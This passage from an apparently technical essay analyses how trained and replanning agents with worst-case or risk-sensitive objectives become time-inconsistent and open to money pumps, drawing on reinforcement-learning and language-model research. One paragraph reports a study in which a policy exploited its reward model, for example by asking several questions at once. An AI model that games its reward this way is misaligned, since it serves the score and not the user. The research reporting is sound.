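A network with fixed parameters could follow a policy of any of these types. A developer could deliberately produce a naive one by training a network to copy a planner that recomputes its best plan at every step.

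The condition for a sophisticated policy is also the stopping condition of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Policy iteration estimates the value of taking each action and then following the current policy, switches to the best action in each situation, and repeats until the policy stops changing. If preferences never reverse, it stops at an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, the three definitions all reduce to optimality. When preferences do reverse, any policy it stops at is sophisticated, but may be worse than the resolute plan as judged from the start.

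The gym agent changes its mind because time passes, whereas the ticket-holder changes its mind because it learns something. The definitions carry over if we replace discounted reward with the lowest average score across the models. A resolute policy maximises that minimum as calculated at the start, while myopic and sophisticated policies maximise a minimum recalculated after each history. The existence theorems don't carry over automatically, because they rely on each branch of the future adding its own separate amount to the total, which is true of discounted reward but not of a policy-level minimum.

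### What a policy has to remember

A stationary policy responds only to the current situation, however the agent got there. Skalse and Abate prove that every problem with a fixed maximum length has a stationary naive policy and a stationary sophisticated one, but that some have no stationary resolute policy.

Their proof uses a choice between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. Half the time, the agent faces this choice at the very start, where the discounted rewards are 2 and 1.5, so the best plan is to take the 2. Otherwise, the agent faces it after two steps. Discounted from the start, the rewards are then worth $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac34$, so the best plan is to wait for the 3. A resolute policy therefore has to choose differently in the two cases, which it can't do without knowing the time. A naive or sophisticated policy discounts from the present, so it takes the 2 in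 both cases and needs no memory.

With discounting, a resolute policy only needs to keep track of time, but a worst-case plan can require much more memory, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, and the other always leads to a bad state, with a reward of 0. The agent then returns to the same choice. The two models differ in which action leads to the good state.

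The best stationary policy hedges between the models, as the lottery between two reward models did, by tossing a fair coin every time, forever. A policy with memory also tosses a coin the first time. It then repeats its first action if that led to the good state and switches permanently if it didn't. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, the two policies guarantee

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma\left(\frac12 + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right).$$

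When $\gamma = 0.9$, these are 2.37 and 4.29, and an agent that knew the right model from the start would get 4.74. A clock wouldn't help the stationary policy, because the time doesn't reveal which action worked.

Before each choice, a trader could also sell a forgetful agent a reminder of which action worked last time. If the agent can act on the reminder, it should pay almost half the value of the good state for it each time. This isn't a money pump by the strict definition, since the network couldn't have remembered for free, but the owner pays repeatedly for information the agent has already seen.

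### Searching over whole episodes

The most direct way to train a resolute policy is to run complete episodes, score each by its final result, and adjust the network so that actions from high-scoring episodes become more likely. Control theorists call the policy this method searches for a precommitment policy. According to *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026), earlier learning algorithms for hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounting mostly aim at precommitment policies.

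Training an agent to follow the best plan doesn't guarantee that it will find that plan. An agent that already owns the coin ticket can learn by gradient steps to hold it, but an agent that starts with cash has to learn when to buy at the same time. Suppose it starts by buying the ticket half the time and holding half of the tickets it buys. A ticket it has bought brings in $35.50 on average, so buying one for $49 loses $13.50. The first updates make the agent hold more often, but they also make it buy less often, so it gets less practice at holding.

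Buying the ticket is worthwhile only if the agent holds it more than 28 times in 29. In the simplest possible network, with one adjustable parameter for buying and one for its response to each announcement, training on the exact gradient lowers the chance of buying from 50% to about 0.5% before holding is common enough to make buying worthwhile. The chance then recovers slowly, because the best plan gains only $1. If the developer stops training early, the policy declines the ticket, as a sophisticated agent would. This mistake loses little money here, since the policy would hold a ticket if someone gave it one. The developer can prevent it by starting some episodes with the agent already owning the ticket.

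A gradient method doesn't necessarily target a resolute plan. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) develops one that targets the sophisticated plan. In *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, Lesmana and Pun (2021) say that nobody has established what is found by two earlier gradient-based methods for objectives that penalise variance, or by a modified form of Q-learning for hyperbolic discounting. To predict a policy's type, we therefore need to know which quantity the algorithm improves at each update, and this often isn't clear from the algorithm's name.

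### Risk measures applied once or at every step

The clearest evidence that an algorithm can miss the plan its objective favours comes from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, which cares about bad outcomes as well as the average. A common risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. It is also a worst case over a set of distributions. For a total reward $Z$ whose outcomes have probabilities $P(z)$,

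$$\text{CVaR}(Z) = \min_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[Z], \qquad\text{where } Q(z) \le 10\,P(z) \text{ for every outcome } z.$$

An adversary may make any outcome up to ten times likelier, and does best by putting all the weight on the worst tenth.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes the caution CVaR provides from the caution an ensemble provides. CVaR can guard against bad luck when the odds are known. The usual minimum over models guards against having the wrong model but is neutral about luck, which it averages over within each model. Both methods take a worst case over distributions, though, so the question of when to take it applies to both.

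A static risk measure applies once, to the total reward of the whole episode. A dynamic one applies at each step to the risk-adjusted value of what follows. With two rewards and a risk measure $\rho$, the two objectives are

$$\text{static: } \rho(R_1 + R_2) \qquad\qquad \text{dynamic: } \rho\big(R_1 + \rho(R_2)\big),$$

where the inner $\rho$ uses what the agent knows after the first step. The dynamic objective is a nested minimum and creates no reversals. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that the static one does. In their two-step problem, which measures costs, the best initial plan has a CVaR of −0.7 and calls for moving up and then down. At one of the later points, however, moving down has a CVaR of 2 and moving up has a CVaR of 0, so an agent that recalculates there abandons the plan.

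Many algorithms learn the full distribution of future rewards for each action, then pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. This combines the two approaches and is easy to mistake for static optimisation. In *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that the procedure doesn't in general solve the static problem unless the risk measure is the mean or a simple rescaling of it.

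In their example, an agent chooses twice between a safe action that always loses 5 and a gamble that gains 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10.

| Plan | Possible totals | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble twice | 200 (81%), 90 (18%), −20 (1%) | 79 |
| Gamble, then play safe | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 |
| Play safe, then gamble | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 |
| Play safe twice | −10 | −10 |

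Gambling twice is by far the best plan, because two losses in a row are rare. But at the second choice, the gamble on its own has a CVaR of −10 and the safe action has −5, so the algorithm learns to play safe there. Given that, gambling first has a CVaR of −15 and playing safe first has −10, so the algorithm plays safe both times and always loses 10. A sophisticated agent would make the same choices. A naive agent would gamble first, intending to gamble again, and then play safe.

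The dynamic objective also favours playing safe twice in this case, but the two methods can disagree in longer problems. The dynamic objective passes a single pessimistic number back from each step, whereas these algorithms pass back a whole distribution and use pessimism only to choose actions. Moghimi and Ku (2025) note in *Beyond CVaR* that the resulting policy may be optimal for neither objective. A developer who chose the algorithm for its static objective could therefore get a policy that doesn't optimise it.

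Both papers fix the problem by giving the agent memory. Zhou and colleagues let the policy depend on the history, and for each history they estimate the total reward of the whole episode, past and future. Moghimi and Ku add two numbers to the agent's description of its situation: the reward it has collected so far and the discount that now applies. For the risk measures they study, nothing else about the past matters. Such a short summary isn't guaranteed to exist for an ensemble of world models, where the agent may also need to remember evidence about which model is right.

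The same thing happens with ensembles if an algorithm learns a separate value for each action under each model and then judges each action by its lowest value. The network learns to sell the coin ticket after either announcement, so it also learns to pay $28 beforehand to keep the referee quiet. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the network doesn't calculate a minimum, but it still pays the $28 every time.

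Value learning has a further limitation when the environment responds to the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in problems like Newcomb's, value learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning policies whose actions still look best to an agent that expects to follow them. If the optimal policy isn't ratifiable, value learners never settle on it. A trader who studies a purchasing agent's policy before deciding what to offer it could create this kind of problem.

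### Training for sophistication on purpose

Some researchers design algorithms to produce sophisticated behaviour. Lesmana and Pun treat the agent at each time as a separate player in a game, who controls one decision and knows how the later players will respond. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own decision. Their algorithm, backward policy iteration, chooses the last decision first, then works back to the start, choosing each decision given the later ones.

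They give several reasons to prefer this to precommitment. In a random environment, events may differ from what the agent expected when it planned, and an agent acting for a person should be able to reconsider as its information changes. Precommitment plans are also hard to compute, because the usual step-by-step methods don't apply to them.

The first two reasons are weaker for a trained policy than for a person with a plan, because a policy already gives a response to every history and so can adapt to any event that training covered. The difficulty of computing the plan is a more serious problem, and it explains why a developer might accept a sophisticated policy even though that policy pays $28 to keep a ticket it already owns.

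A problem can have several sophisticated plans, and Skalse and Abate show that a policy halfway between two of them may not be sophisticated. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* points out that a problem with no fixed end may have no deterministic sophisticated plan. The paper therefore adds a small reward for randomness and shows that an equilibrium then exists. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) takes a similar approach in continuous time, where an equilibrium policy is one that the agent can't improve on by deviating briefly.

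Repeated training can also produce sophistication when nobody intends it. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies agents who must decide when to stop, such as a casino gambler who plans to leave after losses and keep playing after wins, but does the opposite. In each round of the procedure, an initially naive agent observes what it did in the previous round and chooses each action again, assuming that its later behaviour will stay the same. In a problem with $T$ periods, the agent becomes fully sophisticated after at most $T-1$ rounds, because its final decision is correct from the start and each round corrects at least one earlier decision.

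A developer does something similar when they repeatedly deploy a model, record how its conversations go, and retrain each response in light of what usually follows. With the coin ticket, the retrained policy declines after one round, because the naive policy loses money in the recorded data whenever it buys.

But the same training that removes one money pump opens the policy to another. A naive agent that already owns the ticket refuses to pay $28 for silence because it intends to keep the ticket. It then sells for $21, which is a poor decision but not a sure loss, since the ticket might have turned out worthless. After one round of retraining, the agent expects to sell, so it pays for silence.

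### Scoring one response at a time

Language models are often trained in a simpler way, with each response scored on its own. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that high scores on every turn don't guarantee a good conversation. A model helping with an article may write a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't fit together, when it would have done better to ask what tone the user wanted.

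One training method scores each response by simulating how the conversation might continue and judging the result. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way performed 18.5% better on tasks with simulated users than the best baseline, the original model instructed to ask questions. In a document-editing test, looking further ahead generally improved results, and scoring only the immediate response did worse. These were collaborative tasks with no trader trying to profit, but they show that next-turn scoring can make a model neglect later turns.

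A model trained on single turns can have the whole conversation as input and still make little use of it. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when such a model got a question wrong five times in a row, it repeated the same wrong answer in nearly 70% of cases, despite the feedback. A longer memory is therefore not enough to make a policy resolute, because training also has to reward the policy for using that memory.

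Next-turn training can make a purchasing agent choose myopically. As before, a policy that learns to maximise the immediate worst-case value of each trade will buy the coin ticket and then sell it back at a loss.

Training on single responses doesn't have to be myopic, though. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) scores each response by an estimate of how the rest of the conversation will go under the current policy. With one reward and one model of the user, this is ordinary policy iteration and improves the whole conversation. With an ensemble, the result depends on where the developer takes the minimum. If each response is scored by the lowest of several long-run estimates, selling still beats holding after the announcement, and buying now scores −$28. The agent is now sophisticated, so it declines the ticket but would pay not to hear the announcement.

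Training on whole conversations isn't a complete remedy either, because the policy can still exploit a flawed reward over several turns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy on conversations with a simulated patient, each containing up to four of the policy's replies. The policy exploited its reward model in some of the same ways as in single-turn training, such as by asking several questions at once.

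Negotiation experiments are a closer comparison to the purchasing agent, although they don't involve ensemble objectives. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language models could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms over a series of offers. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

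*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leading models sometimes accepted prices that left them worse off than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, first on examples of good bargaining and then by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent. Training on the examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gains from trade but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the deals but lost some of that share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad price.

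A clearer reward gave better results in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The buyer almost entirely stopped exceeding its budget within the first few rounds of training. At first, its opening offers were so low that few sellers agreed. Later, it learned to open low and talk the seller down over several turns. A language model can therefore learn a plan that spans many offers if its reward depends on how the whole negotiation ends.

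The table applies these findings to the coin ticket, for an agent whose worst-case preferences would reverse if it recalculated them.

| Training set-up | Likely type | Offers that exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Search over whole episodes on a policy-level minimum, with full history as input | Resolute, if the search succeeds | None that training covered well |
| The same search, without memory | Resolute only where the best plan doesn't depend on the past | Paid reminders of what it has already seen |
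| Lowest value, or a risk measure, applied again in each state | Usually sophisticated | $28 for silence |
| Subgame-perfect learning, or repeated retraining on its own later behaviour | Sophisticated | $28 for silence |
| Copying a planner that replans at every step | Naive | Buy for $49, sell back for $21 |
| Each response scored by its immediate worst-case value | Myopic | Buy for $49, sell back for $21 |

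## When a fixed policy stops keeping to its plan

A purchasing agent that learned to keep its ticket will continue to do so if training scored the whole game and nothing has changed since. Developers often break one of these conditions by wrapping the network in software that computes a new answer at every offer, or by deploying it among traders whose games never appeared in training.

Fixed parameters don't rule this out. A system that recalculates at every step is also a policy, because it responds the same way to the same history, apart from random draws. But no optimiser has compared its behaviour over a whole game with the alternatives, and the earlier bound on sure losses covers only policies that scored close to the best in such a comparison.

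### Planners that solve the problem again at every step

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a theoretical agent meant to avoid disasters that its designers can't list in advance. It starts with a probability for each of many world models and updates these by Bayes' rule. At each step, it collects the most probable models until together they hold more than a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%. It then solves

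$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the current set of models, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$. The agent takes the next action in that plan, then solves the problem again with a longer history and possibly a different set. This is naive choice.

Suppose the agent has two equally likely models, one giving the drug a 20% chance of passing its trial and the other an 80% chance. It buys the coin ticket for $49, planning to hold it. After the announcement, which rules out neither model, it sells the ticket for $21.

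The agent can lose money even if it starts with a single model in its set, because the set changes as the agent makes observations. Suppose the agent assigns 96% probability to model A and 4% to model B, so it ignores B. A referee will announce "green" or "amber" before a $100 ticket pays out. Under A, the announcements are equally likely, and the ticket pays 60% of the time after green and 40% after amber. The agent buys the ticket for $49, planning to hold it after green and sell it for $41 after amber. But under B, green has a 90% probability, so hearing "green" raises B's weight to about 7% and brings it into the set. Under B, the ticket pays only 20% of the time after green. The agent therefore sells for $41 after either announcement and loses $8.

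Learning can eventually remove the problem. If the agent watches other trials with the same unknown chance of passing, seeing three more passes than failures is enough for it to drop the 20% model from its set. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true model is among those the agent considers, the predictions of all the models in its set converge on the truth. But this is a long-run result, and they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general. A trader may therefore profit from many games before the agent's pessimism wears off.

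The agent can also defer to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted policy. It defers at random, and more often when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst-case value. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would hold the ticket, and $100 counts as a value of 1. Under one of the random rules that Cohen and Hutter suggest, the agent defers about 15% of the time after an announcement and sells the rest of the time.

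Their main safety theorem offers stronger protection. If an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts no reward afterwards. While that model is in the set, the agent avoids the event, which could be "selling a ticket back at a loss". The chance that this protection fails is at most

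$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of belief that the set must cover, $w$ is the true model's initial weight, and $c$ is the no-reward model's weight as a fraction of $w$. If $w$ and $c$ are both 1%, $\beta$ must be 99.999% to bring this limit down to 10%. The protection also ends once the mentor has made such a sale. An agent with only the two drug-trial models gets no protection at all, because neither predicts that a sale would end its rewards.

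Cohen and Hutter's agent takes too much computation to run unless its models are very simple, but practical planners also replan at every step. *MA-WAM* (2026) describes one for teams of agents, with a frozen policy and a frozen world model. At each step, the planner samples several sequences of actions from the policy and uses the world model to predict each sequence's total reward. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats this from the next real observation. With only one world model, the planner has no worst case to recompute. If a developer added more world models and ranked the sequences by the lowest average total reward that any model predicted, this planner would buy and sell the coin ticket too.

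Ensemble planning doesn't always make a policy depart from its plan. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called MOPO that lowers the reward for each imagined step in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty about that step. A planner that used the same penalised rewards and predicted odds throughout would be solving the same ordinary problem repeatedly, so it would keep finding the same plan if it looked far enough ahead.

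Developers who choose a set of world models have to balance keeping the set small against making replanning easy. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, explain that with plenty of data, the smallest sets that reliably contain the true model aren't rectangular. They therefore train one fixed policy by gradient methods instead of planning step by step. A developer who wants to replan at every step with little compute will probably use a rectangular set and accept the extra caution.

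An agent can also adapt after deployment without calculating a new worst case. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) consider an adversary that picks one model at the start and keeps it. A policy's regret is its total shortfall from the best long-run average reward under that model. If a policy's regret grows more slowly than time under every model, the policy has the best possible worst-case average reward, so an agent can achieve this by learning which behaviour works.

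This is a weak defence against a trader, because no finite number of losses changes a long-run average. An agent could lose $28 a thousand times while learning and still count as optimal. Wang and Si recognise that early performance can be arbitrarily poor, and design a policy that limits how poor it gets. The policy follows a plan suited to the worst-case model while testing that model against the data, and switches to learning if the test rejects the model.

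### Choosing among sampled answers

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to recompute. A frozen language model generates several answers, and a reward model selects one. Coste and colleagues' version scores each answer with several reward models and selects the answer whose lowest score is highest. Because this version takes the minimum separately for each outcome, repeating the selection doesn't cause a reversal if the reward models score finished outcomes.

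A selector that scores trading decisions by expected payoff can undo what training achieved. Suppose a policy has learned to hold its ticket 99% of the time, and someone adds a selector that scores holding at its worst case of $20 and selling at $21. The selector then picks "sell" whenever any sample proposes it, so the system sells 47% of the time with 64 samples and 99% of the time with 512.

Newer methods apply pessimism during sampling without using an ensemble. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts badly on a new answer, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error:

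$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\alpha$ is the prediction error.

They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that generated up to 512 answers to each question. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the small network hadn't trained on, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty.

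These tests involve single answers, not a series of offers. The penalty gives each answer one score, so it doesn't create the hedging that makes a ticket-holder depart from its plan. It could still encourage a bad trade by favouring familiar answers. If people usually accept polite offers, "I'll keep the ticket" may look unusual.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that ordinary best-of-N eventually gets worse as the number of samples grows, and they develop a method that doesn't. It penalises the whole distribution of answers for moving away from the original model, using a measure called chi-squared divergence. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler penalty, this one can give different results if a system applies it afresh at each turn. A standard form of the objective is

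$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Suppose a conversation has two turns, with two equally likely replies at each. One of the four possible conversations scores 1, and the others score 0. After the right first reply, a plan made for the whole conversation gives the right second reply 70% of the time. A system that solves the problem again at that point gives it 75% of the time. This change of plan is much milder than selling the ticket after every announcement.

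### Retraining between deals

Many developers train their models again after deployment. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of training that updated both the reward model and the policy. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original base policy was the most robust approach. A policy trained this way doesn't inherit the previous round's plan and has to relearn it.

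Whether a retrained agent learns the same plan depends on where the new training episodes begin. Suppose the manufacturer's agent swaps its credit for the crate of circuit boards in March, and the laboratory announces a match in April. In May, the manufacturer retrains the agent on episodes that begin with the crate in stock and the match already announced. The agent learns to sell, because the trader's $40 is more than the crate's worst-case value of $20. Each round of training found the best policy for its own starting point, but following the first policy and then the second loses a dollar.

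To preserve the original plan, the manufacturer would have to start the episodes before the first offer and include both announcements, which means training on a mismatch that it knows didn't happen. Holding the crate has a worst-case value of $50 only because the two announcements offset each other, so this training isn't a waste of computing power, though it looks like one.

Alternatively, a developer who expects to retrain can look for a plan that later rounds of training won't change. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* traces this approach to the economist Robert Strotz. The approach makes the agent sophisticated, so, like other sophisticated agents, it can be led to pay a trader to stay silent. Retraining can't cause a reversal in a game that starts and finishes between two rounds.

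### Language models that reason about each offer

A language model can recompute a worst case by thinking in text before it answers. If it reasons that the ticket's chance of paying could be as low as 20% and so takes the $21, it has done what the pessimistic planner does, without extra software.

The model's reasoning is part of its output, so training can shape it. If training scores whole games, any reasoning that leads the model to sell the ticket lowers its score, and the bound on sure losses covers the reasoning as well as the trade. But if the model learned worst-case analysis on separate tasks, it may start that analysis over at each offer.

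Some agent software re-evaluates in this way at every step. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) describes a language agent that proposes several actions and predicts the result of each. An evaluator scores the predicted results by how useful they are for the goal, the agent chooses an action, and the process repeats after the next observation. This process doesn't require a worst-case evaluation, so a reversal would occur only if the prompts or the evaluator added one.

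The agent also stores summaries of its successes and failures and consults them later, so its behaviour can change without retraining. After losing $28, a trading agent might find its note about the loss the next time someone offers it a ticket. If it wrote that it should have held the ticket, it becomes harder to exploit. If it wrote only that buying tickets loses money, it may avoid buying but still pay for silence when it already owns one.

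### A game with a different starting point

A policy can also lose its worst-case guarantee without being recomputed, because the best policy depends on which situation games start in. In Grand-Clément's example of hedging across situations, the agent earns $1-t$ in situation 1, and in situation 2 it can play safe for 0 or take a risk for $2t-1$, with $t$ unknown. The best policy takes the risk half the time if games are equally likely to start in either situation, but always plays safe if every game starts in situation 2. No policy is optimal for both starting distributions, even if it remembers its whole history.

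Let $f$ be the probability of starting in situation 1, and $x$ the probability of taking the risky action in situation 2. The lowest average reward occurs at $t=0$ or $t=1$, so the policy guarantees

$$\min\big\{\, f-(1-f)x,\;\; (1-f)x \,\big\}.$$

This is highest when $x = f/(2-2f)$, for any $f$ up to two thirds. The right behaviour in situation 2 therefore depends on how often the agent would have started in situation 1, which it can't tell from a single game.

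A counterparty can exploit this without inventing a new offer, by always presenting situation 2 to a policy trained on the even mix. Its guaranteed average is then −0.5, whereas always playing safe would guarantee 0. The policy loses the worst-case protection it was trained to provide, but this isn't a money pump, because the risky action does well if $t$ is high.

Grand-Clément proves that one policy can be optimal for every known starting state, since the agent can remember where it began and follow the best plan for that state. The conflict arises only when the starting state is random, which lets the agent hedge. He also shows that, among closed sets of world models that include all their own mixtures, only rectangular sets guarantee a single policy that is optimal for every starting distribution, whatever the rewards.

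Pessimistic training from a fixed dataset has a similar limit. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that an optimiser that ignores uncertainty in its data needs good data about nearly every policy, because it may choose any policy the data happen to overrate, whereas a fully pessimistic optimiser needs good data about only one policy that performs well. But the paper's guarantee averages over a single distribution of starting states, so a policy may do much worse than the guarantee if a trader changes where games begin.

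### A bound for rare games

For a game that appears in a fraction $p$ of training episodes, the earlier bound on a sure loss was $e/p$, where $e$ is the policy's shortfall from the best possible score. The bound also holds when the models disagree about how often the game occurs, if $p$ is the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Let $\pi$ be the trained policy, and let $\pi'$ behave identically outside the game but finish at least $d$ dollars better off whenever the game occurs. If model $k$ gives the game a probability of $p_k$, then

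$$J_k(\pi') - J_k(\pi) \;\ge\; p_k\,d \;\ge\; p\,d.$$

This holds for every model, so the lowest score also rises by at least $p\,d$, which therefore can't exceed $e$.

The bound is nearly exact. A policy that acts optimally everywhere else but buys the ticket and sells it back falls only $29p$ short of the best score, because holding the ticket would have gained $1 on average. If $p$ is zero, every response to the trader gets the same training score, so the bound gives no guarantee.

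As before, training must use a policy-level minimum, the network must be able to represent $\pi'$, and every model must count the trader's dollars at full value. The shortfall $e$ is the distance from the true optimum, not from the best policy the developer found. The derivation also assumes that nothing re-optimises after training and that the game doesn't affect rewards elsewhere, for instance by using up a budget the agent needs later.

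A drift penalty weakens the bound, but the amount it adds doesn't grow as the game becomes rarer. The two policies differ only inside the game, so the difference in their average drift also shrinks in proportion to $p$. If every model gives the game the same probability, the bound becomes

$$d \le \frac{e}{p} + \beta\,\big[D_{\text{game}}(\pi') - D_{\text{game}}(\pi)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{game}}$ is the average drift when the game occurs. More training can reduce the first term, but reducing the second requires a smaller penalty or a reference policy with better trading habits.

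Reducing $e$ can require many more steps. Li and colleagues prove that their gradient method gets within $e$ of the best stationary policy in a number of steps proportional to $1/e^4$. If a game becomes ten times rarer, $e$ must be ten times smaller to give the same protection, so the guarantee requires 10,000 times as many steps. The method may work much faster in practice, but a game can't affect training if it never appears. A game with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each episode has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 episodes.

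### How far varied training helps

A developer can respond by training the policy on many different games and adding more of those it plays badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this on a related problem. In its simulated environments, a simple substitute goal led to different behaviour from the intended goal in only a small fraction of levels, and policies trained on randomly drawn levels often learned the substitute.

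The alternative methods used an adversary that searched for levels with high regret (a large shortfall from the best possible score). With one exception, the adversary selected the revealing levels more often than random sampling did. In the Cheese in the Corner environment, every version of this training produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the levels were revealing, and some worked with fewer.

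The same approach should help against money pumps, because buying a ticket and selling it back causes high regret. With $e$ at 10 cents, the bound would fall from $100 to $1 if an adversary raised that game's share of training from 0.1% to 10%. If training reduced the shortfall in every simulated game to at most $e$, no sure loss in any of those games could exceed $e$, however rare the game was originally.

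That isn't always possible when the agent can't tell which game it is playing. Suppose a developer trains a policy half the time on Grand-Clément's even mix and half the time on games that start in situation 2. Across all the training games, $f$ is then one quarter, and under the formula the policy takes the risky action one time in six. Its guarantee falls 0.17 short of the best possible in each type of game. A developer who knew how often each situation occurs could solve this by telling the agent.

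Games that are safe separately can also become a money pump when a trader combines them. Suppose the manufacturer trains one agent to buy and another to sell. The buyer trains on equal numbers of two kinds of $30 ticket, one paying $100 if the drug passes and the other paying $100 if it fails. It learns to buy both kinds because they hedge each other. The seller trains only on the tickets that pay if the drug passes. Those could be worth as little as $20, so it learns to sell them for $21. A trader can then buy one of these tickets from the seller for $21 and sell it to the buyer for $30, making a certain $9, even though both agents are optimal on their own training objectives.

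Training the agents together, with one policy-level minimum over their combined results, would prevent this. Both agents' choices would then have to make sense under the same weighting of the models, and no weighting makes the same ticket worth at least $30 to the buyer and at most $21 to the seller. But this works only if the simulator includes both sides of the business, and traders can invent announcements and contracts that its designers never considered. For those games $p$ is zero, so the manufacturer depends on how well the network generalises.

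## How much a counterparty could extract

Training doesn't limit how much a policy can lose in a game its simulator never included, but the prices at which the policy trades do. The most a trader can make from a ticket is the difference between the policy's buying price and its later selling price. A policy that can't be money-pumped may still lose to a counterparty in other ways.

A counterparty does the most damage through trades that guarantee the agent a loss, such as the $28 that a myopic or naive agent loses on the coin ticket. A sophisticated agent avoids those trades but will pay not to be told something, such as $28 to keep the referee silent.

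A trader can also earn a premium for taking over ambiguity. Suppose the agent owns a ticket that pays $100 if the drug passes its trial. The ticket's worst-case value is $20, so the agent will sell it for $21. A trader who thinks the drug has an even chance of passing values the ticket at $50 and expects to gain $29. The trader takes a risk, as an insurer does, because the drug may fail. A resolute agent also sells, because selling was the best plan from the start.

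Finally, the agent may forgo a gain. If someone offers it the drug ticket for $30, it declines. If the odds are even, it gives up an average gain of $20, but nobody takes that money from it, and the seller still has the ticket.

| Gain | Myopic | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss through trades | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fee for not being told | No | No | Yes | No |
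| Premium for taking over ambiguity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gains the agent forgoes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The figures in the resolute column apply to an agent that has a good plan for the game. The premium also depends on what else the agent owns. If it has one ticket on the drug passing and another on the drug failing, it will receive $100 either way, so a policy that considers all its holdings won't sell either ticket cheaply. A policy that prices each ticket separately will sell both for $21 apiece, exchanging a guaranteed $100 for $42.

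### The ceiling for one round

A trader who knows the agent's range of probabilities can sell it the coin ticket for almost $50 and buy it back for little more than $20. The trader can therefore extract at most $30 a round, the difference between the ticket's value to the agent before and after the announcement. The fee for silence is also at most $30, because a sophisticated agent compares a $50 ticket with the roughly $20 it expects to get by selling.

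The most a counterparty could extract falls as the range of probabilities narrows. If the chance $q$ that the drug passes lies in a range of width $W$ centred on one half, the ticket's worst-case value after either announcement is $50 - 50W$ dollars, so the counterparty could extract at most $50W$ dollars. A range from 20% to 80% gives $30, and a range from 45% to 55% gives $5.

If the whole range is above one half, say 60% to 80%, a match raises the value of the ticket on a fair coin, so the original pump fails. The trader can instead use a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The agent will pay up to $10 to swap a ticket on the drug, worth $60 in the worst case, for a ticket on heads, worth $70. After a match the two tickets pay the same, and after a mismatch their worst-case values are about $39 for the drug and $37 for the coin. In either case, the agent will swap back without being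 paid.

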